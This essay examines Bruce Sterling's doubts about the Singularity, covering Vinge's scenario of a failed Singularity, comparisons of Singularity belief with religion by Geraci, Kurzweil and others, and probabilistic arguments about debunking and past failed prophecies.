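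The symptom that matters most for an intelligence explosion is AI that does AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That looks like the beginning of Good's loop, but it doesn't show that the loop will run away. Because the share rose over six months and people were still checking the work, Sterling's doubts about a sudden break have held up better than his doubts about the technology.

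Nobody can tell whether his remark about self-awareness was right. Dvorsky thought it was beside the point, because specialised systems could escape human understanding and control without being aware. But Vinge had written about computers that wake up, so Sterling had some reason to look for self-awareness. People still disagree. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, argued that AIs were not conscious.

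### The unabsorbed glut

Sterling ended his Edge answer by repeating his 2004 joke about Vinge's glut of riches "never properly absorbed". The joke isn't evidence against the Singularity, because people might fail to absorb new technology whether or not superhuman minds are coming.

It describes 2026 quite well. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, rising to more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) supports Sterling most. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent while the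 models were improving very fast.

Mathematics has a small glut too. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and nobody is going to read it all. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, but that is still far too long for most people to read. But "never" is a strong word for a technology this new, and an intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories wouldn't have to wait for the other three-quarters of American businesses to adopt AI. Slow adoption, like the waterworks in Sterling's 2004 talk, is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for Vinge.

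### What failure would look like

Sterling said that the symptoms of a Singularity were absent, but he listed few of them. Vinge had already listed the symptoms of a Singularity that fails to arrive, in a February 2007 talk at the Long Now Foundation titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen". He made the list because he thought a good science fiction writer should consider alternatives. He didn't mention Sterling in his notes, though Sterling had spoken in the same series. Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

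In Vinge's failure scenario, people never work out how to write the software. Programming stays a job for software engineers. Projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until money can no longer hide the failure. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk cites the FBI and the US tax authority as places where this had already happened. Large automated systems fail too. A bug in air traffic control might bring a dozen planes to the same point in the sky, where a human controller occasionally lets two collide. Customers then stop buying faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends without hitting any physical barrier. People are left with excellent entertainment and some enormous databases that no software can properly exploit. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined nerds in old people's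 homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone.

Very little of Vinge's scenario describes 2026. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review code rather than writing it. Language models exploit enormous collections of text, so the databases that were useless in the scenario now have a use. Demand for hardware hasn't dried up either. In January 2026 Lebkowsky was worried that AI data centres were straining the power supply, although he also told Sterling and the other participants that companies might build too many and have to turn some into shopping malls. Overbuilding of that kind would be a plausible start to Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. Much of his scenario could still happen later, for instance if the systems that now write software start failing on a large scale.

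### Mardi Gras and Lent

Sterling remained doubtful after ChatGPT and its rivals arrived. In *IT'S HERE!*, an article for Newsweek, Sterling (2023) called the excitement "sheer Mardi Gras" and warned that Lent, "with all its penance and remorse", was on the way. The prediction of "disillusionment" in the introductory line above the article may not be his, since editors usually write those lines.

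Sterling was most interested in the monsters, and he picked out three. The paperclip maximiser is a machine that turns everything into paperclips because that is its goal. The shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, had become a joke about what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. The strangest was Roko's Basilisk, which he described as a future superintelligence that travels through time to kill anyone who obstructs its creation. He treated these as folklore, which people need "so they can learn how to feel about life". His version of the Basilisk had changed in the telling, as folklore does. The thought experiment that Roko, an internet commenter, posted in 2010 has no time travel. In it, a future machine might punish people who had foreseen it and hadn't helped to build it.

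In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing, Sterling compared the AI craze with earlier speculative bubbles but noted that this time the people building the technology were part of the crowd, and "mobs of volunteers" were sharing their code online. This was a fair observation about 2023 but a poor guide to what followed, since by 2026 the strongest models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The novelist Rudy Rucker, his fellow cyberpunk, described Sterling's technique as explaining a very modern technology and then sneering at it.

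On one reading of the Newsweek article, Sterling thought superhuman AI was possible but decades off, and that language models would not lead to it. The opposite view, that they were the direct route, looks much more plausible now than it did then. His separate forecast of a hangover had no date, so it can't be proved wrong, even by three and a half years of rising revenue. Investors could lose a fortune on AI without the models getting any worse, just as the dot-com crash ruined companies but left the internet running.

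### Second thoughts on the WELL

Sterling was more careful among friends. In January 2025 he told Lebkowsky that he had never expected people to regard the output of advanced AI as "slop", but he blamed business practice, not the technology. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not won a Nobel Prize for slop, and that machine translation, which Sterling read a lot of, was never that bad. The writer Cory Doctorow said he had asked a chatbot for an essay in his style and got a passable imitation that argued the opposite of what he believed about copyright. Sterling took him to mean that such systems could never manage a nuanced argument. He disagreed, comparing this to the idea that image generators would never learn to draw hands.

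Sterling still doubted the Singularity. He had collected more than 300 shoggoth pictures, and remarked to Lebkowsky that people no longer saw the creatures as agents of "AI-Singularity world-destruction" and were making them into plush toys. The risk he took seriously was surveillance. He told Lebkowsky about a woman he believed to be hiding from the enemies of several governments after an undercover operation. He suspected that the greatest threat to her was AI that might identify her from a phone call to her mother or the shape of her jaw.

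A year later, programmers he respected were telling him that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had given them "godlike powers". He compared their mood with the LSD parties of the 1960s. "I wouldn't believe that the acid is 'godlike,'" he wrote to Lebkowsky, but he was ready to believe that Claude Code was like acid. He had also used LSD as a precedent in 2004, but a programming tool does more than change how people feel about their abilities, because it produces software they can test by running it.

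Sterling had also changed his mind about the business model, without saying so. In 2013 he had said the Singularity didn't have one. Now he complained to Lebkowsky that American science fiction had turned into a way of supporting stock bubbles, with companies selling "the Mars colony, not the satellite cloud". This makes grand stories about the future the business model, which is a much better argument than his old one. It explains why investors might pay too much for AI, but it doesn't show what the machines will be able to do.

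In the same conversation, Sterling conceded more than he ever had. He had long expected a world with fewer and fewer people, but he "didn't anticipate at all" one with "tsunamis of people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could talk, see, translate and make jokes. In 2011 he had promised that there would be no tsunami. He still defended his general outlook, telling Lebkowsky that disillusionment was "something more like a vaccine" than a sadness, and he wasn't ready to trust the new trend. It was so strange that it felt to him like "a collective hallucination" from which people might wake up some year. That description is hard to reconcile with a proof that a computer has checked line by line, though the proof appeared ten months after he wrote.

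## Is the Singularity a religious story, and would that make it false?

Sterling said less about religion than his reputation suggests. In the 2004 talk he called one group of believers "the Rapture of the Nerds" and another "apocalypse millennialists". In his 2013 answer for Edge he dismissed an "AI Rapture". These were jokes about people who disagreed with him. His actual arguments were about money, definitions and the absence of symptoms of a Singularity, and none of them depends on the comparison to religion.

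Sterling came closest to an argument about religion in *Artificial Morality*, an essay on the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, where he wrote that everybody does AI "to feel transcendent". The essay is undated, but it belongs to a series the publication commissioned ahead of a February 2020 conference. A blogger quoted it that January under the same title, *Artificial Morality* (2020), so Sterling had published it by then.

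Sterling was discussing the lists of moral principles that AI researchers write for themselves, which he collected and found funny. He called the researchers "visionary zealots", driven by urges they seemed unwilling to confront. He compared Google's growth into Alphabet, its parent company, to two parish priests becoming Pope. He added that the real Pope would ask whether AI serves God, and that religious leaders would use AI exactly as televangelists had used television.

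Yet in the same essay Sterling wrote of machines much smarter than people, "I take that weird threat seriously". If physicists could find a way to wipe out the planet in the 1940s, he reasoned, there must be plenty of other ways to do it. So he thought the builders were zealots and the danger was real. He complained that they weren't honest about why they did the work. He offered no evidence about what AI researchers feel, and "everybody" is surely too strong.

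### Where the phrase came from

The "Rapture" joke was at least six years old when Sterling used it. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, Shalizi gives the wording as "the Rapture for nerds". A reader in an online discussion with the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross recalled that the character Ellen Ngwethu uses it in the novel to mock the posthuman Outwarders (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*).

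Doctorow and Stross borrowed the phrase as a title for their own fiction. Doctorow admitted in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) that they "nicked" it from MacLeod, and he credited MacLeod again in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007). But Stross said in the 2012 discussion that MacLeod claimed to have picked it up elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember the source and promised to ask again. Nobody else in the discussion named an earlier use. Several people may have thought of the joke independently, as Brand's "techno-rapture" of 1999 suggests.

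Sterling used the phrase more narrowly than most people do now, to mean only the passive believers who were waiting for the Singularity to happen. It suits them because Christians who expect the Rapture don't think they can build it, but it suits engineers who are trying to build the Singularity much less well.

### Geraci's comparison

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010) made the case in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, which compared popular science books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, including the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul. His main modern texts were two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

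In Geraci's reading, the ancient texts follow a common plot. Evil makes good people suffer, but God will soon defeat it and establish a new kingdom, where the faithful will live for ever in glorified bodies. The outcome is certain because God has planned it. Moravec and Kurzweil replace the evil with the limits of the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Evolution takes God's place and makes the outcome just as certain. The new kingdom is cyberspace, where people live on as software after "uploading", or copying their minds into machines. Both men also expect future computers to simulate dead people accurately enough to bring them back, which corresponds to the resurrection of the dead.

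The match with Kurzweil is close, and Kurzweil discusses religion openly. Geraci points out that he called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that a main role of religion has been to rationalise death, because until recently people could do little else about it. He also says that there is no God yet, but that there will be one when intelligence has spread through the universe and the universe "wakes up".

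The comparison is weaker evidence about the Singularity in general. Geraci's main authors don't include Vinge, and some of them fit the comparison badly. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci also read both sets of books before deciding which features to compare, which made a match easier to find.

He also argued that belief in transcendent machines and uploading results from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. As evidence, he contrasted the West with Japan, where Shinto practitioners find sacred power in both natural and manufactured objects. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Popular books on Japanese robotics contain no promise of an apocalypse.

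This suggests that religion affects how people feel about robots. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and a factory robot isn't a superhuman mind. A Japanese engineer who welcomes robots as companions could still accept Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

Geraci went further in Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil* and saw "the emergence of a genuine religious tradition" with sacred books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Religions usually also have worship, weddings and funerals, and most of Kurzweil's readers have presumably never taken part in singularitarian versions of these. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 came closer to religious practice by asking its members to message friends or strangers about the coming Singularity on the first day of every month, by 20:45 at the latest.

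### Where the likeness stops

Vinge and Kurzweil resemble believers in the Rapture in different ways.

| Feature | The Rapture | Kurzweil | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming soon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escape from death | Yes | Yes | Possible, but it troubled him |
| A chosen group | The faithful | People who live long enough | None |
| A divine agent | God | None at the start | None |
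| Moral judgement | Yes | No | No |
| A happy ending | For the saved | Probably | Possibly human extinction |
| A date that can prove it wrong | Only if a preacher sets one | 2029 and 2045 | 2030 |

Kurzweil's chosen group is the oddest of the religious parallels. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, a 2005 interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow described the belief as a promise that if you are "pure and kosher" and your society is just, you will live to see your flesh slough away. He had in mind Kurzweil and Terry Grossman's health book about surviving until technology could make people immortal. But a diet isn't a moral test, because it would work for immoral people too.

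Gnosticism, an ancient movement, may be a better comparison. In *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), an interviewee named Lindvall describes it as the idea that "people save themselves by being smart", and says that Gnostics looked down on ordinary Christians. Sterling's taunt about godlike smart guys is very close to this description.

Setting a date distinguishes the Singularity from a religious prophecy only if its believers are willing to give up the prediction when the date passes. The American preacher William Miller told his followers to expect Christ's return by 1844. His prediction was testable and it failed, but some of his followers reinterpreted it. Vinge's followers won't have to show whether they would give up his prediction until after 2030.

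Vinge's version of the Singularity fits the religious story worst because it has no heaven. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a 1998 message to a discussion of his idea, he again left completely open what the world would be like afterwards. He also thought everybody might die, so his version offers very little comfort.

### The replies

Kurzweil called the comparison "incorrect" in an email quoted in the *promise of rapture for high tech elite* article. He argued that religions arose in pre-scientific times and are "based on faith and not science". This seems to conflict with his own call for a new religion, but the two statements are compatible if he meant that the Singularity would serve some of religion's purposes, such as dealing with death, while the reasons for expecting it came from data. In that case, the comparison is correct about what the belief does for people and leaves open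 whether the data are any good.

In the 2005 interview, Kurzweil also denied that the future would arrive in a rush. He said tiny robots would first kill germs, then cancer cells, and would later enter the brain to improve memory. The Singularity would be "gradual, smooth", a great leap made of many small steps. This separates him from believers in a sudden Rapture, but not from religion, because many Christians have expected the world to improve gradually until it becomes God's kingdom. Theologians call this postmillennialism, and it was popular among nineteenth-century American reformers.

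The interview is most useful where Doctorow moved from religion to how a person's mind would be copied. Kurzweil had proposed doing this partly by letting programs evolve, with the computer keeping the best candidates in each generation. Doctorow objected that evolution needs a test of which candidate is best, and asked how a machine could tell which of a trillion models of a brain was most like a conscious mind, or most like one particular person.

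"It is a sleight of hand in Spiritual Machines," Kurzweil admitted. He now argued that people wouldn't need to search blindly, because better scanners would let them understand the brain region by region. Researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred, and he expected realistic models of all of them within twenty years, by 2025. The AI systems available by then came from training on text and other data, not from copying the brain.

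Even a perfect model of a person might not save that person from death. Kurzweil's test for a copy was whether it could pass for the original in conversation. Doctorow said that he had changed so much in seventeen years that his younger self would fail such a test. Kurzweil replied that people change all the time, and that the particles in our brains are replaced within days while the pattern they form changes only gradually. This supports the idea that a copy could resemble you as closely as you resemble yourself a week ago, but it doesn't establish that you would wake up as the copy, particularly if the original were still alive.

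Kurzweil doesn't mention Sterling in the interview, where Doctorow makes the religious comparison himself. The email was a reply to a journalist. Dvorsky did reply to Sterling by name in 2013, but about money and technology. Vinge was more relaxed about the charge of faith. In 2012 he told philosophers who had made it that some of the people involved might well be acting partly on faith. He said this was fine, because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less. He recommended considering several scenarios and watching for symptoms and benchmarks.

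### Does a comforting story have to be false?

Stross put the hostile view most bluntly in *dude you broke the future* (2018), where he said that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion" and gave up the Singularity as a way of explaining the future. He also saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon, or that anyone beyond a few university departments wanted it. He said the tools people were getting were no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. But a 737 is much faster than a seagull, and Vinge's argument depended on machines that outperform people, whether or not they resemble them.

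The likeness to religion can support a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unreliable because its causes have little to do with its truth. Critics have suggested several causes. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, said in the 2011 article that the Singularity offers rational, unreligious people the comfort that heaven offers to others. *The Materialists' Rapture*, in the religious magazine *First Things*, similarly describes belief in a transhuman future as a replacement for lost faith. Geraci points to the surrounding culture.

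A contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* places the idea in a long history of hopes for salvation outside a society that is often unkind to nerds, but says they believe in it anyway. The contributor's reason is that weapons of mass destruction were spreading fast and "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to want a Singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely.

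Some made-up numbers show how far this kind of argument can go. Suppose a Singularity is coming in 200 of 1,000 worlds like ours, so the starting estimate is 20 per cent. People tell stories about a Singularity in 90 per cent of the worlds where it is coming and in 60 per cent of the worlds where it isn't, because the stories are comforting either way. That gives 180 worlds with a true story and 480 with a false one. Someone who hears the story should therefore raise their estimate from 20 per cent to 180 out of 660, or about 27 per cent.

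So the story is weak evidence for a Singularity, as the debunkers say, but it is still evidence. If people were equally likely to tell it whether or not a Singularity was coming, hearing it would leave the estimate at 20 per cent. Hearing it would lower the estimate only if people were less likely to tell it when a Singularity was coming, and it is hard to see why they would be.

A critic could reply that the religious shape matters separately, because people with good evidence would tell plainer stories. Suppose that half of the true stories have a religious shape, compared with three-quarters of the false ones. That leaves 90 true stories and 360 false ones, which returns the estimate to 20 per cent. On these figures, the religious shape cancels the story's support for a Singularity but doesn't make the story evidence against one. If the shape is equally common among true and false stories,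 it doesn't change the estimate.

Other evidence can easily matter more than the debunking argument. Suppose researchers observe something four times as likely in a world where the Singularity is coming. Someone who started at 27 per cent should move to 60, and someone who had ignored the story completely should move from 20 to 50. The debunking argument is a good reason not to be impressed by how many clever people believe in the Singularity, but it doesn't bear on chips, benchmarks or whether AI can do AI research.

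The Singularity's resemblance to religion does show where to look for wishful thinking. The promise of surviving death is the most comforting part of Kurzweil's forecast, and it is where Doctorow found the sleight of hand. Predicted dates deserve the same suspicion. A participant in the 2012 discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted Kelly's remark that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the Singularity, and that is about as late as he could hope to live, even with a strict diet. Kelly's remark fits Vinge less well, since he died in 2024 and had never been sure that he would enjoy the result.

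Sceptics have motives too. Somebody who has spent thirty years learning a profession may find it comforting to believe that no machine will ever do it better.

Unlike ordinary believers, Sterling's zealots are trying to build what they believe in. Faith doesn't bring the Rapture closer, but a researcher who longs for transcendence may work harder on AI, and an investor who shares that longing may fund it. If Sterling was right about their motives, those motives make superhuman machines slightly more likely.

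### Which predictions count as failures?

A separate argument is based on the record of past predictions rather than on motives. People have predicted an imminent end of the world many times, and it hasn't ended. Under a simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next prediction comes true after n failures and no successes is 1 in n + 2. After 98 failed prophecies, it would be 1 per cent.

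Most of the failed prophets got their dates for the end of the world from scripture or visions, so their failures mainly show that these are bad ways to date it. The failures would be a serious problem for Vinge only if his prediction belonged on the same list. The list is also biased, because if a prophecy that everyone would die had come true, nobody would be here to count it.

Earlier predictions about AI are a fairer comparison, and they have a poor record. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not in the twentieth century, and Vinge knew that enthusiasts had already been promising one for thirty years. These failures are a good reason to distrust exact dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that such machines will ever be built, since inventors failed to build aeroplanes for a long time before they succeeded.

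Shalizi gives another answer in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), arguing that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, distance and time no longer constrained people as they once had, and human life changed beyond recognition. In his view, it was over by the end of 1918.

If Shalizi's example counts, total transformations are real but rare. Including the invention of farming, there have been perhaps two in ten thousand years, or about a 0.6 per cent chance that one begins in any given thirty-year period. That is even lower than the prophets' 1 per cent. But this estimate treats the present as a period picked at random, even though no earlier period had machines that could write software and prove theorems. Shalizi's example also involves no superhuman mind, so it is a precedent for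 the upheaval but not for the cause Vinge had in mind.

In 2004 Sterling compared the Singularity with the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses rather than with failed prophecies, and in *Artificial Morality* he again compared it with nuclear physics. The nuclear comparison is much less reassuring than a list of sects whose prophecies failed, because physicists warned in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and had built one six years later.
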